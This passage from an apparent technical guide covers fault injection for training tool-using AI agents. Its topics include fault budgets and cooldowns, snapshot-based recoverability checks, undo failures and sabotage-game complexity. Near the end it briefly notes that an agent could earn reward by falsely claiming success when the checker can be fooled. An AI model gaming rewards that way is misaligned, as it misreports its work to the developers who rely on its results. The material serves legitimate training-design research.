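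Moonpool's *Attrition*, part of the documentation for a simulation framework, describes a setting called max_dead that caps how many machines may be down at the same time. It recommends setting the cap to the number of failures the system should survive, which is one for a database with three copies, or two if three of five machines must stay up. Crashed machines restart after a random delay, by default between one and ten simulated seconds. After a fixed period the faults stop, and the simulator lets the remaining work finish before it checks the results.

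An agent needs a stricter limit because the damage from faults adds up. Over a long test, the simulator can crash machines any number of times, because a machine that restarts can rejoin the database. But an agent never gets back the calls it has used, so a developer has to limit the total number of faults as well as the number at any one time.

Even for databases, a cap on simultaneous failures doesn't always guarantee survival. One of Moonpool's crash types also deletes the machine's stored data. Suppose the simulator wipes the three machines one after another, and each restarts before the next crash but has no time to copy the data back. All the data is lost, although only one machine is ever down at a time. As with fault B, the damage is permanent even though the number of faults stays within the limit.

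#### Restoring a working core

The other approach is to allow almost any failure for a while and then restore enough of the system for it to recover. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes one such test, "swizzle-clogging". The simulator picks a random set of machines, cuts their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and then restores them all one by one in a random order. Swizzle-clogging won an informal contest among the engineers to find the toughest bugs. The simulator can also inject enough failures to make the database unavailable, return the simulated hardware to a state from which recovery should be possible, and check that the database recovers.

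The agent equivalent is a closing stretch, but it can hide weaknesses if everything works again during it. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* describes how this happened with the developers' own database. Their simulator used to inject random faults that always healed eventually. This was a good way to test safety (the database never gives wrong results) but a poor way to test liveness (the database keeps making progress), because a stuck database could start working again as soon as the fault healed.

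In the second mode, after a period of random faults, the simulator picks a quorum, a group of machines large enough to run the database, and repairs everything within it. It makes all failures outside the quorum permanent and then checks that the quorum can process every transaction.

The new mode soon found a bug. Machine A had lost two log entries and was asking the other machines for copies. B had only the second entry and C had only the first. A alternated strictly between B and C, so it always asked B for the first entry and C for the second, and neither had the entry it was asked for. In the old mode, A would eventually have restarted, resetting its request counter and breaking the pattern before anyone noticed.

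An agent that only waits or retries succeeds whenever the fault clears by itself, like a stuck database that recovers after a restart. TigerBeetle's approach suggests a better rule for the end of an episode: guarantee one complete route and make all faults outside it permanent. In the shop with the swap tool, the program could keep the swap working and permanently disable ordering while the old order still exists, so the agent would have to find the working route. The switch scenario in Bench2Robust does almost the same thing, but sets the permanent fault at the start of the episode.

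The analogy doesn't hold for time limits. TigerBeetle's simulator can run for as long as the database needs after the repair, but an agent may have only two calls left, and a guaranteed route is useful only if the agent has enough calls to take it.

### Raising the limits as the agent improves

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues raised the fault budget in set phases. In NoisyAgent, Chen, Cai and colleagues instead started training with no disturbances and raised the difficulty whenever the success rate in disturbed attempts came within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean ones. They measured this gap separately for each type of disturbance and disturbed at most half of the attempts.

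This rule can also reveal unsolvable episodes, though it wasn't designed to. If a share *u* of the disturbed attempts is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds in only 1 − *u* of them, so its gap can't fall below *u*. Once more than 5% of the disturbed attempts are impossible, a perfect agent can never trigger the next increase. In the exchange task, a generator that picks faults A, B and C equally often would leave a perfect agent with a gap of 33 points. The schedule would stall without removing fault B.

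The gap can also be small because the model fails nearly every task, clean or noisy. In their tests, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model completed 1.75% of clean travel tasks and 0.75% of noisy ones, a gap of one point. A developer should therefore also require a minimum success rate on clean attempts before raising the difficulty.

Chen, Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested the 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks:

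| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Disturbing every attempt during training gave worse results than training without noise, even when the test was noisy. Most of the method's benefit came from limiting the share of disturbed attempts, while the schedule added only 1.5 points. These figures come from one domain and one model size, so the small differences may not hold elsewhere.

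The method doesn't check whether a tool fault is recoverable. When the researchers altered the instructions, they tried to keep the user's goal intact so that the changes wouldn't make a task unsolvable. But a language model alters some tool responses, and nothing stops it from removing information the agent can't get elsewhere. The cap on disturbed attempts limits the share of such episodes but doesn't rule them out.

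#### Retrying learned from other kinds of disturbance

Some training improves recovery without any tool faults, learned adversary or budget. *When Simulation Lies* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on random disturbances that a developer can write into a task before it starts, such as typing errors and duplicate tool names. The training left out faults that occur while a tool is running, which lowered accuracy by roughly 30% in tests across 21 models. The trained model still closed about 27% of the gap these faults caused. The paper suggests that the training made the model retry more persistently.

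Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe a narrow test in which a single fault always hit the first call. An agent that meets one fault at the start has all its spare calls left, and if the fault clears, it only needs to retry. Retrying alone would help much less against a permanent fault, and after fault C it would create a duplicate order. The result suggests that agents can learn simple retrying easily, so a developer might save the budget of injected faults for cases where retrying is the wrong response.

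### Faults that persist or come in bursts

Budgets, caps and cooldowns all produce faults that are short and well separated, but real faults are often neither. The strongest evidence is the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues drew from bug reports. Of these, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent (bursts of faulty and correct behaviour), and only 0.75% were transient. A random generator with a cap of two consecutive failures imitates only the transient faults and perhaps the shortest bursts.

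They also tested agents on this mix, using 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two model sizes. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the result almost entirely reflects permanent faults.

Faults are less persistent than bug reports suggest, but an agent would have to deal with permanent faults even if they were only a small minority. The study's figures also show that a count of failed calls can be misleading. Under the same fault settings, one framework met 8.6 faults per run on average and the other two met 2.3 and 1.8, because frameworks that make more calls run into the same broken tool more often. With a budget of five failed calls, the tool would often have been repaired for the first framework but rarely for the others.

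Limiting faults by their cause is therefore safer than limiting them by the number of calls they spoil. The developer can allow one permanent fault per episode wherever another route exists, and count random timeouts separately. These limits don't cover bursts, in which a tool fails several times, works once and fails again. A generator could draw the start and length of each burst at random and discard any burst that would use more calls than the agent has to spare. The agent would then practise with clustered faults that it can recover from.

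### When the agent learns the limits

An agent trained under fixed limits may learn those limits. If every tool works on the third attempt, it may learn to try three times and never look for another tool. Once the fault budget is used up, nothing else can go wrong, so the agent has no reason to check further responses. If episodes end with a long stretch without faults, it may learn to trust whatever it reads late in an episode.

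A cooldown is likely to be the most misleading of these rules. It guarantees that the call after a fault works, so the agent learns to trust a response more when it follows a fault. In a burst, such a response is less trustworthy, because one fault makes another more likely. Suppose the response to a replacement order is lost, and the next order lookup returns an outdated list without that order. An agent that trusts the lookup because it follows a fault would order a second replacement.

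Varying the limits makes them harder for the agent to learn. According to FoundationDB's *Client Testing*, the library that applications use to connect to the database contains points where it can produce an artificial error. The first time a run reaches one of these points, the library decides at random whether to enable it, and an enabled point then produces an error only some of the time. A training program could similarly draw a new budget, cooldown and closing stretch for each episode, from ranges that keep the task within its spare calls. The agent could still learn the ranges, but it couldn't rely on any particular call being safe.

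Bench2Robust's tests under looser limits are mildly reassuring, since the trained system didn't collapse when tools could fail three times in a row instead of two. But they don't test whether an agent learns to rely on a cooldown, because Bench2Robust has no cooldown that applies across tools. A direct test would compare two versions of fault C after training. In one, the order lookup that follows works normally. In the other, it times out twice before it works, which still leaves the agent enough calls to finish. If an agent trained with a cooldown succeeds only in the first version, while an agent trained without one succeeds in both, the first agent has probably learned to rely on the cooldown.

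## Checking recoverability when tools change stored data

Budgets and cooldowns only estimate whether an agent can still finish after a fault. In a simulated shop, a developer can check this directly by copying the shop's state, injecting the fault and trying to finish the task from there.

### The check, step by step

1. Run the agent until just before the call that the fault will hit, and take a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment's state from which a run can resume.
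2. Apply the fault. For a lost response, let the tool run and discard what it returns.
3. Resume from that state with the calls the agent has left. The calls can come from a reference solution, which is a script the developer wrote, or from a solver, which is a model attempting the task.
4. Compare the final stored data with the task's goal.
5. If the data meet the goal, save the run as a witness run, which proves that the task could be finished.

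The check gives these results for the exchange task:

| Fault | Snapshot before | Calls left after the fault | Continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Call 2 | 8 | Repeat the stock check, then steps 3 to 6 (5 calls) | Witness |
| B | Call 5 | 5 | Retry the order until no calls are left | No new order, so no witness |
| C | Call 5 | 5 | Look up the orders, then confirm (2 calls) | Witness |

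The reference solution needs rules for handling failures. A script that retries every failed call would produce a witness for A. After C, it would place two new orders, so the developer would wrongly discard C.

In step 4, the developer should test each of the goal's conditions separately instead of requiring the data to match those of an undisturbed run. Kraishan counted a run as recovered only if every field of its final state matched that of an undisturbed run by the same model, but even two undisturbed runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Some of those mismatches may have been real failures, since some undisturbed runs hit the limit of 15 calls, but an exact comparison would also reject a correct run whose new order had a different order number. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test separate conditions in *AgentRewind*. Each of the 82 engineering tasks in their benchmark, MettleBench,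 has a list of executable checks, and a run succeeds only if its final state passes all of them.

The conditions should cover what the agent told the customer as well as what it stored, because a wrong value that the agent reads and repeats to them leaves no trace in the database. After a silent fault, Kraishan's agents reached the matching state in 60.4% of trials, close to the rate in undisturbed trials, although they often failed to notice the wrong value.

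### What a witness proves

A witness shows that a fault is recoverable, no matter who or what found the witness. A failed search rules out only the runs it tried, but to show that a fault is unrecoverable, the developer has to rule out every possible run. That is possible for fault B because only the ordering tool creates orders, and it no longer works.

A witness applies only to the position in the snapshot, so the developer should take the snapshot from the protagonist's own run, not from a clean reference run. If nothing in the shop depends on the time, the developer can reuse a two-call witness for any run that reaches the same data and knowledge with at least two calls left.

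If the tools can fail at random, one success shows only that the chance of success is above zero. To show at 95% confidence that a strategy succeeds at least 90% of the time, the developer would need 29 successes in a row from the same snapshot (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

### What a snapshot must hold

If the snapshot leaves something out, the check can reject a recoverable fault or, worse, produce a false witness for an unrecoverable one.

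| Part of the state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Databases | New orders from an earlier attempt remain, so a correct run ends with two |
| Files | A saved stock list from a later attempt shows the replacement as sold out |
| Sessions and running programs | The shop refuses every call because the agent is no longer logged in |
| Clocks | The reservation expires while the check is waiting to start |
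| Random seeds | An unrelated random timeout makes the solver fail |
| The simulated user | The user has already ended the conversation, or picks a different replacement |
| The agent's own context | The solver repeats earlier lookups, or knows something the agent never saw |
| The fault layer | The ordering tool works again, and B gets a false witness |

The restored files and program state must come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that no longer exists on disk, and restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its state was saved.

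*Belayer*, a system for recovering from machine crashes during agent training, avoids this by freezing the agent's container between two actions. It saves the files and running programs together, links them to the model's context at that point, and marks the snapshot as usable only when both parts are complete. Tests crashed containers at arbitrary moments in three artificial sequences of six actions that changed files, memory and a random number generator. After each crash, the system restored the latest snapshot, or restarted if there was none, and repeated the remaining actions. All 593 interrupted runs ended in exactly the same state as an uninterrupted run. If the trials were independent, the error rate is below about 0.5%, but only for these simple sequences.

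Neither *Belayer* nor AgentRewind can restore a remote service. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and *Belayer* assumes that a sandbox prevents the agent from changing anything outside it. The shop and any payment service must therefore run inside the simulated environment, or the second attempt will start with the charges from the first still in place.

### Undo commands are a poor substitute

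A developer might hope to avoid snapshots by testing a fault and then undoing its effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested how well common undo methods work:

- For files, they combined four text formats, four situations and three recovery methods, for 48 observations. In some situations a colleague edited the file after the agent did.
- For Git, which tracks versions of code, and SQLite, a small database, they ran six existing tools in 16 situations with two texts each. A full repeat gave the same results.
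- For browsers, they typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, all twice.

| Change | Undo method | When it worked | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Restore a saved copy | No later edits (4 of 4) | Erased a colleague's later edit (8 of 8) |
| Git commit | Move the branch back one commit | Ordinary commit (2 of 2) | Lost the record of an unfinished merge (2 of 2); removed a colleague's later commit instead of the agent's (2 of 2) |
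| New SQLite table | Delete the table | Plain table (2 of 2) | Left an internal table behind when rows were numbered automatically (2 of 2); erased a row added later (2 of 2) |
| SQLite update | Write the old values back if the row hasn't changed since | No later edit to that row (4 of 4) | Left the row alone after a later edit, so the agent's change was not undone (2 of 2) |
| Unsaved text in a closed tab | Reopen the tab | Plain text box in Chromium and Firefox | Plain text box in Safari; formatted-text editor in all three |

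A more careful method for files merged the saved copy with the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to test particular claims about undoing, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. The browsers also differed in version, settings and automation method, so the differences in their results may not come from the browsers themselves.

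Even so, the failures are a good reason to restore a complete snapshot. Restoring one destroyed a colleague's work in the file experiment, but nobody else is working in a training simulator, and the snapshot also restores any simulated customers. A browser agent's snapshot needs to include the live page, with any half-typed text, because the address and saved login aren't enough.

The solver may also use undo commands during its run, so the goal should require that other people's data survive. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted the table after another person had added a row to it, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but that person's row was gone.

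The paper mainly proposes a scale of five Reversibility Classes for tool calls. R0 calls have no effect, R1 calls are restorable, R2 calls are compensable at a bounded cost, R3 calls are hard to recover from, and R4 calls are irreversible. The scale is similar to the four classes by Zhai and colleagues, but it adds a level for changes that only a person or an outside process can reverse. A call's class also depends on who may restore the data and whether outsiders have already seen the change.

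Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels with AI assistance and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original label and 67 were higher. A developer could use the labels to find calls that deserve a check, but the labels can't replace the check. A label describes what happens when a call succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover a lost response.

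### When a call takes effect but its response is lost

After fault C, the shop holds a new order that the agent doesn't know about. A machine crash during a call creates the same uncertainty. *Belayer* notes that the call may have had no effect, completed, or stopped halfway, and that repeating it can duplicate lasting effects. Its system returns to the last complete snapshot and lets the model generate new actions from there. That suits an accidental crash, but it would remove the situation that fault C is meant to teach, and a deployed agent can't return a real shop to an earlier state.

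The agent can check whether the order went through with a status query, such as looking up the customer's orders. Alternatively, the ordering tool can accept a unique request identifier, and the agent attaches the same one to the original call and any retry. If the shop has already processed that identifier, it returns the existing order. The table shows how many calls each method takes after the timeout, including the confirmation.

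| Method | Order arrived | Order never arrived | Order arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the orders, then act | 2 calls | 3 calls | May create two orders |
| Resend with the same identifier | 2 calls | 2 calls | 2 calls, one order |

Identifiers make some positions recoverable that otherwise wouldn't be. With two calls left, an agent without an identifier has to guess, while an agent with one can resend the order, confirm it and always succeed.

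A status query cannot prevent a duplicate order if the first order arrives late, because the lookup shows nothing and the agent orders again. The query is reliable only if every write takes effect before the next call. Identifiers also fail to prevent duplicates if the connecting software creates a new one for each retry, because the shop then treats the retry as a separate order. The snapshot must also include the shop's list of processed identifiers. Without it, a correct retry creates a duplicate, and the check rejects a recoverable fault.

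After injecting fault C, the developer should also confirm that the new order is in the database. If the layer accidentally blocked the call, the agent would see the same timeout, but the developer would be testing a different fault.

### Faults that leave the data unchanged

Faults that only block a call are much easier to certify. If the fault leaves the shop's data unchanged and the tool works on a retry, any successful continuation recorded from that point is still valid. The developer only has to check that it fits in the remaining calls. In a clean run of the exchange task, the stock check and the steps after it take five calls. The agent has eight calls left after fault A, so the clean run serves as a witness. A single clean run can certify a temporary blocking fault at any of its six calls in this way.

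Kraishan's study used faults that never left the data half-changed. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose environments run locally as Python programs that store data. Of 400 candidate tasks, 312 ran locally, had three to ten user turns and came with an executable solution, and Kraishan sampled 24 of these. Six models attempted each task twice with no fault and twice with each of four faults:

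| Condition | Final state matched a clean run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Each fault could fire starting at the step equal to half the number of user turns. The median fault fired at step 3, while the benchmark's solutions had a median length of 7 calls. Before collecting data, Kraishan automatically tested every task to confirm that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a wrong value did not change the stored data. The study had 1,920 trials, including two extra sets of runs that tested a different prompt.

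Kraishan's claim that recovery was always possible is doubtful for the missing tool, which Kraishan also calls a loss that no retry can undo. The injection layer chose the tool to remove from those used in the benchmark's own solution, so some tasks may have become impossible if the tool stayed missing. The low score for that fault could reflect either weak agents or unsolvable tasks. Running an adapted solution from the faulted state with the remaining calls could have identified which tasks were still solvable.

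Training only on faults that leave the data unchanged, such as Bench2Robust's explicit errors, can also teach an agent to retry every timeout, which is the wrong response to fault C. A more realistic set would mix blocked calls with lost responses. The agent then couldn't tell from a timeout whether the order was blocked or only the response was lost, so it would need up to three calls after the timeout instead of two. The developer could also no longer certify such a timeout by counting calls in a clean run.

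### A reference solution that knows where the fault is

If a developer's script contains the correct size, it will complete the exchange and produce a witness even when the order lookup returns the undetectable wrong size from the earlier example. The witness proves that a successful sequence of calls exists, but not that an agent could know to choose it.

The developer can use a stricter check in which the solver isn't told about the fault:

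1. Build every situation that would look the same to the agent. For the wrong size, one situation has a false response, and in the other the stored order really is for that size.
2. Give the solver the agent's transcript and its remaining calls, but don't mention a fault.
3. Run the same solver several times in each situation.
4. Take its lowest success rate across the situations, and accept the fault if that rate reaches the required level *q*.

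The lowest rate shows when a solver succeeds only by following a fixed habit, such as always treating the recorded size as wrong. The table compares the two checks. In its last two columns, the solver looks up the orders after a timeout at step 5 and chooses at random between the two sizes.

| Fault | Reference that knows the fault | Untold solver, this situation | Untold solver, worst situation |
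|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C, five calls left | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| C, two calls left | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Undetectable wrong size | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds half the time |

Even a solver that isn't told what happened can produce a misleading witness when tested in only one situation. With two calls left after fault C, the solver looks up the orders, finds the new one and confirms. If the order had never arrived, the solver would have used its last call to place it and had none left to confirm. For fault B, the comparison leaves out look-alike situations that no solver could finish, as the definition of recoverability does.

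The stricter check will also reject some faults that an agent could detect, because a solver may miss an error it isn't told to look for. Using a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting, may not help. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families in 450 matched pairs of faulted trials. The reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate. Prompting two models to check each result briefly raised detection by only 0.6 and 2.5 points, both within chance variation.

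It therefore makes sense to use both checks. The informed reference takes few resources to run and finds most faults that are plainly recoverable in principle. The untold solver then tests whether an agent could recover without inside knowledge. If the solver fails, the fault may still be worth keeping if the developer can point to a response that contradicts the false value before the agent has to use it. He and colleagues required this for their benchmark.

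### Solvers that rewind and remember

For hard faults, a solver can search for a witness by returning to an earlier snapshot whenever it gets stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that restores the environment and the agent's context but keeps notes on what went wrong. The method reviews a run when the agent asks for help or after a set number of steps. If the run looks hopeless, a model chooses to return to the latest point before the cause of the failure appeared.

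The notes contain the goal, general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. They leave out the current state, because that information may be out of date after a rewind. Suppose the solver responds to fault C by ordering again and finds two new orders. After rewinding, it can usefully remember that the first order had gone through, but a note that the customer has two new orders would be false.

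Yu and colleagues compared the method with five others on household tasks, science experiments and general questions that require tools. The table shows the average success rate over the three benchmarks.

| Model | No recovery method | Best other method | Rewind with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 62.86% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 76.54% |

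On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method, which uses both notes and rewinding, succeeded 76.75% of the time. Success fell to 70.48% without rewinding and to 69.37% without notes. The researchers injected no faults, so the agents were recovering from their own mistakes. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that the method would find more witnesses after tool faults.

A witness found this way has the same problem as an informed reference. After the rewind, the solver knows that the first order had arrived, so it can confirm at once. That run proves a successful route exists, but a single attempt without the notes might not find it. The developer should therefore retest the fault with a fresh solver that sees only the original transcript. The route must also work without rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues, whose agents can also rewind, screened each MettleBench task for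 a valid solution that only moves forward.

### Searching every possibility

If the number of possible calls is small, the developer can search all of them, which can also prove that a fault is unrecoverable. Let *V*(*s*, *h*, *k*) be 1 if the agent can guarantee success from stored data *s* with *h* calls left and up to *k* further faults, and 0 otherwise. If the agent can see the data, then

*V*(*s*, *h*, *k*) = max over calls [ min over outcomes of *V*(*s*′, *h* − 1, *k*′) ]

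Here *s*′ is the data after the call, and *k*′ is *k* − 1 if the adversary injects a fault and *k* if it doesn't. The maximum is over the agent's choices, and the minimum is over the adversary's. The value is 1 once the data meet the goal, and 0 if the calls run out first.

If the agent can choose among six calls at each step and has five calls left, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences without further faults. With 20 possible calls, there are 3.2 million. The search is usually much smaller, because many sequences lead to the same data and the program needs to evaluate each state only once for each number of calls and faults left. After fault B, the remaining calls can change little except the reservation and the customer's messages, so the program needs only a short search to find that no reachable state contains a new order. A tool that accepts free text has too many possible inputs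 to list, so the developer would have to restrict it to a fixed set of messages.

Fault-tolerant planning uses the same idea to find plans that still work after a limited number of errors. Domshlak's method, as described in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020), converts this search into an ordinary planning problem that existing planning programs can solve. The method requires a formal description of what each tool does, which a developer may have for a simulated shop but rarely has for a real one.

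The method in the 2020 paper plans for less ambitious goals when the original one becomes unreachable. The same approach would help a developer who rewards correct stops, because fault B can have a witness for the lesser goal of truthfully telling the customer that the order failed.

#### When the adversary may strike again

A solver that has survived one fault may still fail after the next. If its behaviour is predictable, the developer can test every placement of further faults. With five calls left and up to two timeouts, there are at most 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 cases. With 20 calls left and up to three timeouts, there are at most 1,351 cases, and the number grows if the adversary can choose among several kinds of fault.

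Sabotage games show how hard this problem can become in general. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes the basic version, in which a runner moves along the connections of a network towards a goal and a demon permanently removes one connection after each move. The runner has a winning strategy if it can always make a move after which it can still win, whichever connection the demon removes next. If each connection stands for a tool call, removing one is a permanent fault. The original shop has only one route to the goal, so a demon that removes the order call wins immediately. With the swap tool there are two routes, but only until the agent cancels the old order.

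*On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) studies a version of the sabotage game in which the saboteur disables points in the network instead of connections. The difficulty of finding a winning strategy depends on the saboteur's budget and on what the other player, the traveler, can see.

| Saboteur's budget | What the traveler sees | Difficulty |
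|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All disabled points | Polynomial time |
| Fixed | None of them | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed | Only nearby ones | EXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Any of the above | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the network. No efficient method is known for PSPACE-complete problems, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. These results describe large networks, so a short tool task may still be easy to solve.

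The polynomial result depends on the saboteur having a small budget of strikes. If the saboteur can strike anywhere in a network with 100 points, there are about 10,000 combinations of position and damage with a budget of one strike, 505,000 with two and 16.7 million with three.

Whether an agent can recover may also depend on whether it can see the fault. In an example by Raju and colleagues, an intruder can disable one router, and the sender can guarantee delivery of a message only if it sees which router is down. Permanent faults with clear error messages are therefore much easier to certify as recoverable than silent ones. An exhaustive search for silent faults has to track the set of situations that fit the agent's observations, and *n* situations can form up to 2ⁿ such sets.

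### What a check costs

The snapshot itself can be cheap. Dong and colleagues measured several systems on software-repair tasks:

| System | Taking a snapshot | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Copying files and repeating earlier actions | not given | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. Its restore time rises to 0.009 seconds when the fast copy is no longer in memory. Snapshots can take much longer under heavier load. In *Belayer*'s tests, saving one after every action took an average of 7.4 seconds on a solid-state drive and 39 seconds on a hard disk. The caption for these measurements still says "REDO", so they may be provisional.

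The solver usually accounts for most of the compute. For fault C, a scripted reference needs two calls if the order arrived and three if it didn't, so checking both situations takes five calls and no model. A solver that isn't told whether the order arrived, making four attempts in each situation with up to five calls per attempt, uses up to 40 calls. A training group of eight full episodes uses up to 80, so the solver check can add up to half as many calls as the training itself. If the solver succeeds as often as the stronger agent (80%), four attempts will find a witness for C 99.8% of the time, but they give only a rough estimate of the lowest success rate.

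Let *κ* be the cost of a check as a share of the cost of a training group, and *u* the share of candidate faults that are unrecoverable. If the check makes no errors, the average cost of each useful group is

1 / (1 − *u*) without checks, and 1 + *κ* / (1 − *u*) with them.

Checking every fault saves compute only if *u*, the share of unrecoverable faults, exceeds *κ*, the compute for a check as a fraction of the compute for a group. The scripted check uses about 6% of a group's compute, so it is worthwhile even for most random fault generators. The solver check uses 50%, so it saves compute only if more than half of the candidates are unrecoverable, as they might be with an adversary rewarded for failure. The threshold should be lower if the checker can be fooled, because the agent can then also earn reward in unrecoverable episodes by falsely claiming success.

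When checking every fault is impractical, the developer can group faults by tool, type, number of calls left and whether an irreversible action has already happened, then check a random sample from each group. If all 59 faults sampled from a group have witnesses, then at 95% confidence less than about 5% of the group is unrecoverable. Groups with many missing witnesses need a full check or a closer look at the solver. If the adversary is still learning, the sample should come from its most recent choices, because it may have learned to exploit unrecoverable faults that an earlier sample missed.
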